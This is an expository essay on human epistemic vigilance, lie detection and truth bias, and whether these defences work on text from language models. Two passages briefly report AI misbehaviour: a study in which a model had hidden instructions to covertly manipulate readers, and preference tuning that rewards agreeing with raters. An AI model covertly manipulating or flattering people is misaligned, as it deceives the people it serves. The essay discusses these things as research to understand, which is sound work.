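# Human defences against deception and manipulation, and whether they work on machine-generated language

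## What the defences are and what it would mean for them to transfer

Epistemic vigilance is psychologists' term for the mental processes people use to judge whether to believe what others tell them. People use it with relatives, salesmen and newspapers, mostly without noticing. They now also read a great deal of text generated by large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers disagree about whether habits people formed in dealing with one another still protect them when they read this text.

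For example, a stranger on a train recommends shares in a small mining company and says the price will double by spring. The listener knows that shares seldom double in a few months, so she is doubtful from the start. She wonders how he would know, whether as a geologist or from something he read, and what he wants, including whether he owns the shares himself. When he mentions a drilling report due in March, she asks herself whether good results would really double the price or whether buyers expecting them have already pushed it up. That evening she asks her sister, who works in a bank, about the claim.

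Two of her checks concern the content of the claim (is it plausible, and is the argument good?) and two concern its source (does he know, and what does he want?). Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) make the same distinction in *Epistemic Vigilance*. They say a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and that whether someone is reliable can change with the topic and the occasion. For example, a friend who gives good advice about Japanese prints may no longer be reliable when she has one to sell. The call to the sister is a further check, but other people's agreement adds evidence only if they reached their view independently. If the sister had heard the tip from the same stranger, her agreement would add very little.

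### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) divide persuasion by how it works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgement instead of giving them reasons to assess. The researchers treat deception as a type of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes another person to hold a false belief.

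A person can deceive without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr." and hopes that the staff will take him for a wealthy physician. The stranger on the train could do the same by truthfully saying that he put his savings into the company last year, without mentioning that he sold last week. Deception also requires success, so if the listener does not come to believe anything false, the speaker has only tried to deceive him.

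The words "on purpose" are hard to apply to machine-generated text, because philosophers dispute whether a program can intend anything. A person who passes on an honest mistake misinforms without deceiving, at least on the stricter definitions. The same encyclopedia entry discusses an intermediate case, in which a man with no opinion about a bridge's condition convinces a woman that it is safe when it is not. Some philosophers count this as deception because he meant her to believe something he did not believe himself. A model that produces a false sentence may resemble this man more than a liar. The classification matters less for readers' defences than for blame, because readers have to guard against both accidental and deliberate misinformation.

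Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews attempts to define it as influence that bypasses reason and finds them either too strict or too loose. Hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses reason in the way subliminal advertising is popularly thought to, but if every non-rational influence counts, so does dressing well for a job interview. Nagging and guilt trips are also hard to fit to this definition, since the target can usually see exactly what is going on. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery, others as pressure, and others as either. The definition in terms of judgement and inspectable reasons works for the central cases but will not settle every borderline one.

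Being persuaded by a sound argument is not a failure of defence. If the listener reads the drilling report, follows the reasoning and buys, she has changed her mind because of the premises and not because she trusted a stranger, so her vigilance has worked. An experiment that records only how far people's opinions moved therefore cannot show whether anything got past their defences. Akbulut and colleagues faced this problem. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they compared people who discussed a topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to argue for one side, with people who read one-sided information cards. They named their main measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because fair and manipulative arguments could both have produced the change.

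### Vigilance and trust

An older view in psychology holds that people believe first and check afterwards, if they check at all. Its best-known support comes from an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and his collaborators. Participants read statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal indicating whether it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, participants later tended to remember false statements as true, as one would expect if people accept statements automatically and need extra effort to reject them.

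Sperber and colleagues think the materials explain the result. Learning that a Monishna is not a star has no consequences for anyone, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. They cite later experiments in which Uri Hasson and two co-authors used a similar design with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. They also object that, if people examine a message only when the circumstances call for it, something must already be monitoring the circumstances.

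They propose instead that vigilance runs alongside comprehension. To understand an utterance, a listener has to take it provisionally as worth believing, but the same utterance also triggers a search for reasons to doubt it. If she finds none, she accepts it. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, as long as the trust isn't blind. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can relax among strangers because each keeps some watch on where the others are heading and pays closer attention when someone lurches.

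The paper describes several of its own assumptions as rather speculative, and it draws together other people's research without testing the whole account. In this account, vigilance is a search for reasons to doubt. This matters especially for machine text, because a message that offers no such reasons is accepted, whether or not it should be.

### Discrimination and truth bias

The question of how well the defences work has two parts, which people often confuse. Discrimination is the ability to tell true messages from false ones. Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages true more often than the mix of truths and lies warrants. Someone who believes everything has a very strong truth bias and no discrimination. *Deceptively simple* explains that the percentage of correct answers can hide this. If five of ten statements are true, that person scores 50%. If eight are true, she scores 80%,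 although she is no better at spotting lies.

Lie-detection research provides figures for both quantities. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies of people without special training, and *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports their averages. Participants correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which means they judged 53% of the lies true. The eight-point gap between 61% and 53% is their discrimination, which is small. Both figures are above 50% because of their truth bias, and overall they judged about 57% of messages true.

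People's truth bias, their tendency to believe what they are told, can change without changing their ability to detect deception. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites replication work in which more trusting people showed more truth bias but were neither better nor worse at detecting deception. They believed more lies and doubted fewer true statements. Similarly, a reader who distrusted everything a machine wrote would reject its correct answers along with its errors, and would be no better at telling them apart.

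Truth bias is sensible when most messages are honest, because believing them takes little effort and is usually correct. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes a "truth-default state" in which people rightly believe honest messages but fall for lies. This default misleads people more often when more messages are false, so a habit that works in conversation with neighbours may work badly with another source.

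### How a language model produces text

Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the training text contains so much accurate writing, the likely continuation is often true. But Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, stresses that nothing in this process corresponds to the doubt that makes a person pause or search for a word. False output is as grammatical and well organised as true output.

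Most developers then tune the model further. People rate its answers or choose between two, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This tuning does much to make an assistant helpful and polite, but it also favours whatever else raters like, including agreement with their own opinions. Whoever deploys the model can also add instructions that the reader never sees. In one condition that Akbulut and colleagues tested, the model had hidden instructions to pursue a covert goal using specified manipulative techniques. In another, it had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive. A reader may therefore find the same fluent manner in an assistant meant only to answer her questions and in one instructed to influence her.

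### The test of transfer

A cue is any feature of a message or speaker that a listener uses to judge reliability, such as a hesitation, a job title, a sales commission or a well-written paragraph. A defence that relies on a cue transfers to machine-generated text if the cue is available there, it still indicates how reliable the text is, and readers still use it.

Availability is the simplest condition to check. The stranger on the train had a face and a voice, and perhaps glanced nervously at his telephone, but a typed answer has none of these cues. Losing them may matter less than it seems if Levine is right that the behavioural cues people associate with lying are mostly uninformative.

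Validity takes some arithmetic. Cue validity is how much more often a cue appears with reliable messages than with unreliable ones. Suppose that 80% of people who know a subject write about it fluently, and that 20% of people who do not know it also write fluently. (The numbers here are inventions, for illustration only.) A reader who begins at even odds and then sees fluent prose should multiply the odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

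$$\frac{P(\text{informed}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{uninformed}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.80}{0.20}=4$$

Four-to-one odds are a probability of 80%. Clumsy prose would have been equally strong evidence in the other direction, bringing the probability down to 20%.

If a machine writes fluently 99% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong, the ratio is one and the odds stay even. Fluency is more common than it was among people, but it no longer helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A reader who still applies the ratio for human writing will feel 80% sure of statements that are true half the time. The even starting odds are only for simplicity. If a model has answered nine in ten questions of some kind correctly, the reader may reasonably be 90% sure of its next answer, but that confidence comes from the model's record, since its fluency adds no evidence.

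A cue can also mislead, so that relying on it is worse than ignoring it. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) found that readers identified machine-written health text as machine-made 69.7% of the time when it was accurate and 48.5% of the time when it was pseudoscience. On those figures, a reader who dismissed whatever sounded machine-made would have rejected a larger share of the accurate text than of the pseudoscience. This is a single preprint, and its participants seem to have avoided this mistake, because their guesses about authorship appeared unrelated to whether they believed the misinformation.

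Whether a cue is used depends on the reader. Adjusting trust to each topic and speaker takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people often rely on quick general impressions instead. They describe an experiment in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and the ratings correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. People use faces as a cue whether or not the cue is valid. A reader may also ignore a valid cue, such as a reference she could look up. She is worst off when she still uses a cue that has lost its validity, because when a cue is missing she at least knows that she has little to go on.

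Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, holds that people are hard to fool and if anything reject too much of what they hear. Maynard accepts Mercier's evidence that human persuaders mostly fail, but he questions whether the same defences transfer to machine text. He holds that human vigilance may not be suited to judging such text, because its fluency and helpfulness are real but do not carry the information they would carry in a person. He presents this as a hypothesis that has not yet been tested directly, and he expects the effect to be weaker when readers know the subject well, have been warned, or are comparing the machine's answer with other sources.

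## How the defences evolved and how children acquire them

Maynard's doubt about machine text rests on the assumption that something has adapted human vigilance to human speakers. Sperber and colleagues think natural selection was responsible for much of this adaptation, because people need some protection from speakers whose interests differ from their own if talking is to stay worthwhile. They draw on biologists' work on animal signals, where the same problem arises in a simpler form.

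### Why anyone listens

In biology, a signal is something an animal does or displays, such as a call or a patch of colour, because of its effect on other animals. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that signals mainly serve to manipulate others. A sender can benefit from a receiver's reaction whether or not the signal is accurate. But receivers evolve too. If reacting to a call harms them on average, selection favours those that ignore it, and the sender then gains nothing by calling.

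In a later paper, Krebs and Dawkins considered both senders and receivers. Noble summarises their prediction in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*: when interests conflict, manipulative senders and sceptical receivers enter an arms race, and signals take more and more effort to produce. Signals can take as little effort as "conspiratorial whispers" if the two sides share the same interests.

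Human conversation falls somewhere in between. Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, sets out the payoffs from a single statement. The speaker gains if the listener believes her, whether or not the statement is true. The listener gains by believing a truth and loses by believing a falsehood. If he rejects the statement, he gains nothing and may miss something useful. A listener who believed everything would invite exploitation, but rejecting everything would mean losing the benefits of learning from others.

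A little algebra shows how much honesty a listener needs. Let *p* be the chance that a message is honest, *b* the benefit of believing a true one and *c* the cost of believing a false one. Leaving honest mistakes aside, listening pays on average when

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a listener gains 1 by believing a true message and loses 4 by believing a false one, believing messages benefits him on average only if more than 80% of them are true. At exactly 80%, the gains from four true messages cancel the loss from one false one. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold falls to 50%. So it can make sense to believe a stranger about the way to the station but not about mining shares, even if he is equally honest about both.

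### How cheap words can be honest

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animal signals are reliable because they burden the animal that makes them, an idea he called the handicap principle. Only a healthy peacock can carry a large tail, for example, so peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of health. Alan Grafen gave the principle a mathematical form in 1990, in a model where the same display burdens a weak male more than a strong one. This difference matters more to the signal's reliability than the size of the burden.

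Honest speech has no equivalent of the peacock's tail. In *The Evolution of Testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian points out that an honest utterance is usually no harder to produce than a dishonest one. (Writing at least took time, but language models have largely changed that.) If only the difficulty of producing signals could keep them honest, nobody would have reason to believe what anyone said.

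Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that signals need not be costly to be honest, even when interests conflict. They constructed a cost-free honest equilibrium for Grafen's model and for another standard one by Charles Godfray, in which a chick signals its hunger to a parent. An equilibrium is a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In such a state, a penalty for lying can keep speakers honest even though no honest speaker ever incurs it.

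Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* distinguishes these penalties, or deterrents, from handicaps. Honest signallers pay for a handicap as part of being honest, whereas only dishonest ones pay a deterrent. The same discussion expects signals that depend on deterrents to be less reliable than handicaps, which seems right, because a deterrent works only if somebody finds out. Suppose a lie would gain the speaker *g*, listeners would discover it with probability *q*, and discovery would cost her *k* in lost trust and business. She does better to be honest if

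$$q\,k>g$$

If a liar gains 1 from a lie and loses 10 from a ruined reputation, a chance of discovery just above 10% is enough to make the lie not worth telling. Michaelian, drawing on work by Thom Scott-Phillips, says that keeping people honest has the same two requirements, that others can check what people say fairly easily and that liars suffer when exposed. Neither holds for a stranger on a train, whom the listener will probably never see again.

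People have less to gain from lying when they share interests. Parents teaching their own children, or two people carrying a table downstairs, seldom benefit from misleading each other. But Lachmann and colleagues found that language does not require interests to coincide fully. The game-theory model in *Cheap talk when interests conflict* produces low-cost signals even between individuals with opposed interests, as long as they deal with each other repeatedly.

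Repeated interaction is an imperfect safeguard, though. People go on believing relatives, colleagues and politicians whom they have caught lying. Sperber thinks this is often sensible, because each speaker has information that nobody else has, if only about himself, and a lie in one situation is poor evidence about what he will say in another. Powerful people may even prefer loyal flattery to the truth.

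### Simulated liars and sceptics

Deception and scepticism can also arise among simulated agents that nobody designed to deceive or doubt. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer who walks to either an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. A simple buyer considers only how much she likes each fruit and how far away it is, so if she walks a long way to the apple, the seller can infer that she loves apples and charge more for them. A more sophisticated buyer foresees this and chooses her first fruit partly to mislead him. A seller who foresees her trick reinterprets her choice or ignores it.

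These agents all maximise their rewards and differ only in how many steps of the other agent's reasoning they can follow. The result suggests that scepticism could come from a general ability to work out what others want, without a separate mechanism for detecting deceit. But the researchers built that ability into the agents, so the simulation cannot explain how people came to have it.

Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, simulated a population of 100 agents, five of whom play in each round. A player can put 1 unit into a common fund, which the simulation triples and divides equally among all five. If everyone contributes, each ends up 2 ahead. A player who keeps her unit while the other four contribute ends up 2.4 ahead, so she gains more by cheating. Agents copy strategies that earn more, and ordinary punishers can fine those who openly fail to contribute.

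The researchers then added deceivers, who keep their unit while appearing to contribute. Ordinary punishers don't detect them, so the researchers also added interrogators, who pay to question other players and to punish any deceivers they find. Cooperation recovered when institutions investigated both open cheating and deception, case by case and without central control. The researchers chose the fines and costs, and agents spread strategies by imitation, which resembles social learning at least as much as genetic inheritance. The simulation therefore supports the claim that checking can sustain honesty, but it doesn't show how people came to have the habit of checking.

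### Honest speakers or vigilant hearers?

Sperber and colleagues reason that, since people communicate so much despite the risk of deception, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit. Michaelian accepts that people look out for deception but doubts that they catch much of it. He finds two possible arguments in their paper. One is that lies are so common that trust would be ruinous without vigilance. The other, more modest argument is that people would benefit even from blind trust, and vigilance increases the benefit by filtering out some lies.

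With the values used earlier (*b* = 1, *c* = 4), a listener who believes everything loses an average of 0.5 per message if 70% of messages are honest. To avoid this loss, she must either filter messages well or stop listening. If 90% are honest, she gains an average of 0.5 per message, and a perfect filter would raise this to 0.9.

People are poor at telling lies from truths. In the lie-detection studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, participants believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies. A listener with that record would need about 78% of messages to be honest, only slightly less than the 80% needed if she believed everything. If 90% were honest, she would gain only 0.34 per message, less than by believing everything, because she would reject so many truths. This calculation is crude, because participants in such studies typically judge videotaped strangers, without the background knowledge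 or opportunity to check that people often have in ordinary life. Still, it shows why poor lie detection is a serious problem for an argument that depends on listeners catching liars as they speak.

Michaelian's own explanation is that most people are honest most of the time. Liars risk their reputations, and most feel bad about lying. Above all, he thinks, lying is hard work, because a liar has to invent a coherent story, suppress the truth, and monitor both her own behaviour and the listener's reaction. Since these deterrents make lies rare, listeners do well to believe people by default and become watchful only when something is odd, such as a speaker's sudden nervousness. He grants that this watchfulness is useful, but calls its contribution minor.

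In *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), Sperber replies that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of vigilance. The 2010 paper had suggested that speakers have fewer opportunities to gain from lying when their audiences are vigilant. If so, a low rate of lying does not show that vigilance is unimportant.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian agrees that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from someone else, and that the prospect of discovery deters liars. But he calls this a normal sensitivity to evidence and reserves "vigilance" for detection in real time. If later checking counts as vigilance, the two positions are much closer. They still differ over how much people would lie if listeners stopped checking altogether, and no one can test this on a whole society. Guilt and the mental effort of lying would presumably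 still restrain some people.

A language model generates false sentences by the same process as true ones, so it does not face the extra work that makes lying hard for a person. If Michaelian is right that this difficulty keeps people honest, readers of machine text have lost a protection that required no effort from them. If Sperber is right, readers' own checking has provided more of the protection, though it restrains a source only if someone responds to the errors readers find.

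### What children can do, and when

Children provide more direct evidence, because researchers can watch the defences appear. In studies that Sperber and colleagues review, children notice at 16 months when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by age two they often contradict statements they think are false. They can also say false things for fun. *Epistemology for Beginners* (Mascaro and Morin, 2015) quotes a 21-month-old who pointed to a cup of milk, said "Beer!", laughed, and added "Beer no!"

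Children begin to choose between informants by age three. When experimenters introduced one puppet as kind and another as mean, three-year-olds tended to prefer the kind puppet's testimony. In the standard test of whether children take accuracy into account, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly, and the child then decides which of them to believe about something new. Sperber and colleagues say that three-year-olds already seem to prefer the accurate informant, although Michaelian reads one of the studies they cite as showing this clearly only for four- and five-year-olds. According to *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, children also consider an informant's confidence and access to the facts.

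Children learn later to recognise that someone wants to mislead them. Olivier Mascaro and Sperber told children that a puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies. Three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet anyway, while children aged four and over inferred that the opposite of what it said was true. To do this, children have to understand that the speaker knows one thing and wants them to believe another. Other studies found that four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

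At about the same age, children start to pass the standard false-belief test, in which they have to predict that someone will look for an object where she left it because she doesn't know that another person has moved it. Sperber and colleagues doubt that children become wary because they have just discovered false beliefs, since newer tests that need no words suggest that children in their second year already expect people to act on them. They suggest that better self-control may explain both the wariness and the success on the test, or that growing vigilance makes children pay more attention to what others wrongly believe. Between four and five, children also grow warier of people who present themselves as better than they are.

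### Evidence that young children are too trusting

Vikram Jaswal and his collaborators argue that three-year-olds have a specific and very strong bias to trust what people tell them. In one experiment, an adult repeatedly told children that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. These children kept looking where she said, but others who saw her mark the wrong place with an arrow soon learned to look elsewhere. In a second experiment, children who could see and hear the speaker were more likely to be misled than those who only heard her.

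Mascaro and Morin's survey of similar studies reports that three-year-olds may keep trusting a misleading informant for up to ten trials. The survey includes cases where the informant points instead of speaking, so the bias may be less specific to speech than Jaswal's arrow experiment suggests.

Mascaro and Morin also tested 13 two-year-olds with a coin supposedly hidden in one of two boxes. When the experimenter said the coin was not in the red box, 11 chose the other box. But when a puppet said it was in the white box and the experimenter added that this was not true, 10 of the 13 still followed the puppet. Eight children got the plain denial right and the puppet's claim wrong, and none did the reverse. The sample is small, and two-year-olds may not understand the word "true". But in the researchers' later studies with older children, three-year-olds could treat both beliefs and statements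 as false. They suggest that young children can recognise falsehood but often fail to use this ability because they are trusting, which makes sense for people who know little and depend on a few caregivers.

The findings on trust and selectiveness are more compatible than they first appear, because a child with two informants can prefer one without deciding that the other is lying, while a child with only one has to believe him or guess. Children's answers are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested a surprising claim and found that it was false, yet between 29% and 43% of them, depending on the experimenter, still endorsed it afterwards, possibly out of politeness.

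Children can also be selective on grounds that have no obvious connection to reliability. *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* reports one such bias. The same paper cites evidence that one experience of an adult's unreliability can reverse children's initial credulity. This shows that they can learn quickly in at least some settings, but it is in tension with the ten trials of misplaced trust.

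Michaelian objects more broadly that the experiments on kind and accurate informants give children information they seldom have about speakers in ordinary life. The researchers tell children whom to distrust, let them watch an informant make mistakes, or have an informant contradict what the children can see. The experiments show that children use a bad record once they know about it, but provide little evidence about whether they can spot a liar without such information.

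### A special ability to catch cheats?

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that people have an evolved ability specialised for detecting cheats. Their main evidence comes from a puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, usually by choosing A alone or A and 4.

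Most people do much better if the rule is "if someone is drinking beer, they must be over eighteen" and the cards describe a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. They check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cosmides found that participants also did well with strange rules about invented tribes, as long as each rule allowed a benefit only to someone who met a requirement, so familiarity was not the explanation. When she reversed the wording of such a rule, many participants still chose the cards that would expose a cheat, although different ones were now logically correct.

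Critics accept that performance improves but dispute the reason. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak found similar improvements with rules about permission that involved no social exchange, and proposed that people learn general patterns of reasoning about what is allowed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the two puzzles differ in logic as well as subject, since the drinking rule is about what people ought to do and the vowel rule describes some cards. Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto found that people also did well on purely descriptive rules when the rule-breaking case was made more relevant to them, and argued that the puzzle mostly shows how people interpret the rule.

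Cosmides, Tooby and their supporters have since added other evidence, including a patient with brain damage who reasoned much worse about exchanges than about safety precautions. This difference is hard to explain if one general ability handles both, but the finding comes from a single patient.

Even if cheater detection exists, it would not amount to lie detection. The cards state truthfully what each person drank or how old he is, so the participant only has to know which ones to check, but someone listening to a liar has no such reliable information. Sperber and colleagues treat cheater detection as only one of several abilities for choosing partners that children's early vigilance draws on.

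### Inherited or learned

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that evolutionary psychologists attribute too much to genes. She argues that many distinctively human ways of thinking, including the ability to understand other minds, are "cognitive gadgets" that children acquire from the people around them. Her model is reading. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a mechanism for reading it, yet practised readers recognise words instantly and involuntarily. A skill can therefore be fast and automatic without being inborn. If her view applied to vigilance, children would inherit general learning abilities and an interest in other people, and would learn from their elders habits such as asking how someone knows something.

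In a 2019 commentary on Heyes's work, Sperber replied that evolved dispositions and culture together shape most human cognitive skills, so these skills are neither instincts nor gadgets. The 2010 paper also allowed for both biological and cultural evolution. The developmental evidence cannot settle how much each contributes. A 16-month-old has already heard more than a year of speech, so she could have learned to notice a misused word. The change at four might come from maturation or from several years of conversation with people who sometimes tease, joke and lie. Comparing societies that raise children to trust in different ways would tell us more.

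Much of the account of how these defences evolved is inference, because there is no record of how often early humans lied or how their listeners responded. Since people still communicate despite the risk of deception, Sperber and colleagues infer that vigilance evolved alongside language. Michaelian reasons similarly that lying must have been rare, though he also cites surveys in which most people today report lying infrequently. The evidence from other animals is only suggestive. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to an individual that has given repeated false alarms, but they may just be treating its calls as noise. Wacewicz (2021), in *Why Are no Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, agrees with Michael Beecher that other clever species may lack language because their members' interests conflict too much, which fits the theory but does not test it. The direct evidence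 comes from the behaviour of living children and adults.

A defence that is an inherited response to a fixed cue changes over many generations, even if the cue has stopped being useful, while a learned defence can change within a lifetime. Sperber noted in 2001 that evolved mental systems are reliable in the kind of environment they evolved in but may fail in others. His example was perceptual illusions, which are rare in familiar surroundings but easy to produce artificially. Michaelian suggests that a strong truth bias may have suited small groups, where lies usually came to light, but may no longer suit people who deal with many others only once.

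A reader who takes fluent prose as a sign of knowledge may likewise have inherited this response or learned it. If she inherited it, it may persist after she learns that it is unreliable, much as an illusion persists after someone explains it. If she learned it from years of dealing with people, it should weaken as she encounters fluent statements that she later discovers are wrong. On Sperber's mixed view, she may have inherited the tendency to look for signs of reliability and learned which signs to use, in which case she could learn to use others.

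## Detecting lies from behaviour and wording

*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes a survey that asked people in 58 countries how liars behave. In 51 of those countries, the most common answer was that liars avoid eye contact. People also commonly mention fidgeting, stumbling over words and a higher voice. American courts rely on similar beliefs when judges tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour in deciding whether to believe the testimony. Text from a language model shows none of these signs, so if they do expose human liars, readers of machine text have lost a valuable defence.

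### How often people are right

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, with 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 strangers, who each spoke for just under a minute. Usually, half of the messages were lies. The judges had no training or equipment and had to decide on the spot.

People correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, an average of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied little between studies. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extremes came mostly from studies with few judgements, where luck matters more.

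Bond and DePaulo also express the result as an effect size of about 0.40, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This describes the same performance as the 54% figure, though it sounds much better. An effect size divides the gap between judges' responses to truths and lies by the spread of those responses, so a small gap can still count as a moderate effect if the spread is also small. The percentage is more useful to a juror judging one witness.

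Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other presumed experts did no better than non-experts at judging the same messages. Hartwig and Bond add, from a later analysis, that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies, so there is little hope of finding and relying on a few gifted lie-catchers.

People's confidence in their judgements does not predict their accuracy either. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined results from 18 groups of judges and found a correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, indistinguishable from zero. Judges were more confident when they believed a message, whether or not it was true. They were also more confident when judging true messages, perhaps partly because they believed truths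 slightly more often.

Judges were slightly more accurate when they had already seen or heard the speaker, at 56% compared with 52% when they had not. People who badly want to be believed look less honest, whether or not they are lying. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a stereotype of liars as anxious and ashamed. Most liars feel little shame about their own lies, so they don't match the stereotype, but a frightened person telling the truth may match it well.

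### Why liars are hard to spot

Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give off few signs worth looking for. Hartwig and Bond tested these explanations with a method called the lens model, which compares the cues that accompany lying with the cues that make people think someone is lying. It splits accuracy into three parts:

$$r_{\text{accuracy}}=R_{\text{lying}}\times R_{\text{judged}}\times G$$

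$$0.21=0.36\times 0.63\times 0.93$$

All four quantities are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Accuracy is the correlation between being judged a liar and being one, which is 0.21. The measured cues predict who is lying with a correlation of 0.36 and whom judges will suspect with a correlation of 0.63. *G*, the correlation between these two sets of predictions, is very high at 0.93.

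People detect lies poorly mainly because the cues are weak. If judges' use of cues had perfectly matched how the cues actually relate to lying, accuracy would have risen only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they had also applied the cues with perfect consistency, it would still have been only 0.36. In other subjects where researchers have used this method, the cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80.

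The figure of 0.93 needs some caution because Hartwig and Bond obtained it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers. This is valid only if whatever the cues miss about lying is unrelated to whatever they miss about judges' suspicions. When they replaced this assumption with typical values from other fields, they got between 0.73 and 0.86. But a more direct comparison supports their conclusion. In 25 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured both kinds of cue, the cues that went with lying and those that went with suspicion had an overall correlation of 0.72.

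People also judge deception better than their stated beliefs would suggest. Eye contact is almost unrelated to lying, and although people say in surveys that liars avoid it, it correlates only weakly with judges' suspicions (−0.15). Judges are right to suspect accounts that lack detail, but they do so more strongly than the evidence warrants: detail correlates at −0.37 with being judged deceptive and −0.20 with actual deception. *Deception detection research* criticises philosophers of testimony, particularly Elizabeth Fricker, for relying on popular beliefs about how liars behave. Hartwig and Bond's evidence suggests that ordinary judges rely on those beliefs less than they claim.

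One cue, seeming competent, does look badly misleading. It had the strongest correlation with seeming honest (0.59 in absolute size) but almost none with actually lying (0.02). The second estimate is rough because it comes from only three studies, with 90 speakers. It is still worrying for readers of language models, which nearly always write competently.

Wording may also contain information that human judges miss. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used stories by people who had either described a recent event in their lives or invented one from somebody else's summary. Participants who rated the stories' truthfulness could not tell the two kinds apart. A program trained on several thousand similar stories classified 78% correctly, but it may have learned patterns peculiar to this collection.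 For a simpler program, which classified 64% correctly, the most useful word stems included "ago", "year" and "recent", which would presumably be of little help in judging other kinds of statement, such as a salesman's claims.

People may not take full advantage of a program that is good at detecting lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth. An accurate model scored 0.90, but people who had its advice scored only 0.76.

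### Believing people by default

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains why people manage well enough despite being poor lie detectors. Levine (2014) proposes that people presume honesty until something prompts suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with facts they know. The theory depends on most people being honest most of the time. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, conclude from earlier research that they are, and that most dishonesty is fairly harmless or well meant.

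If people believe most messages, they will be right about truths more often than about lies, a pattern that Levine calls the veracity effect. Their overall accuracy then depends on how many of the messages are true. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed this in a simple formula. With *t* as the share of true messages and Bond and DePaulo's figures for the two kinds of accuracy, it becomes

$$\text{accuracy}=0.61\,t+0.47\,(1-t)$$

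When half the messages are true, accuracy is 54%. With equally skilled judges, it rises to 59.6% if nine in ten messages are true and falls to 48.4% if one in ten is true. Bond and DePaulo give similar estimates, but point out that the estimates hold only if people's readiness to suspect lies is unrelated to how common lies are.

If nine in ten messages were true, a listener who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. The participants in these experiments would do far worse, because they rejected 39% of true messages. But they knew they were supposed to look for lies and had to judge whether each message was true. In ordinary conversation people probably believe much more, as Bond and DePaulo acknowledge.

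The experiments also contained a far higher proportion of lies than most people meet in a normal day. In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the messages were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data from the perspective of truth-default theory, and one of its main topics is the effect of these even mixes. The 54% figure is a fair summary of the experiments, but it shouldn't be taken as people's success rate in daily life.

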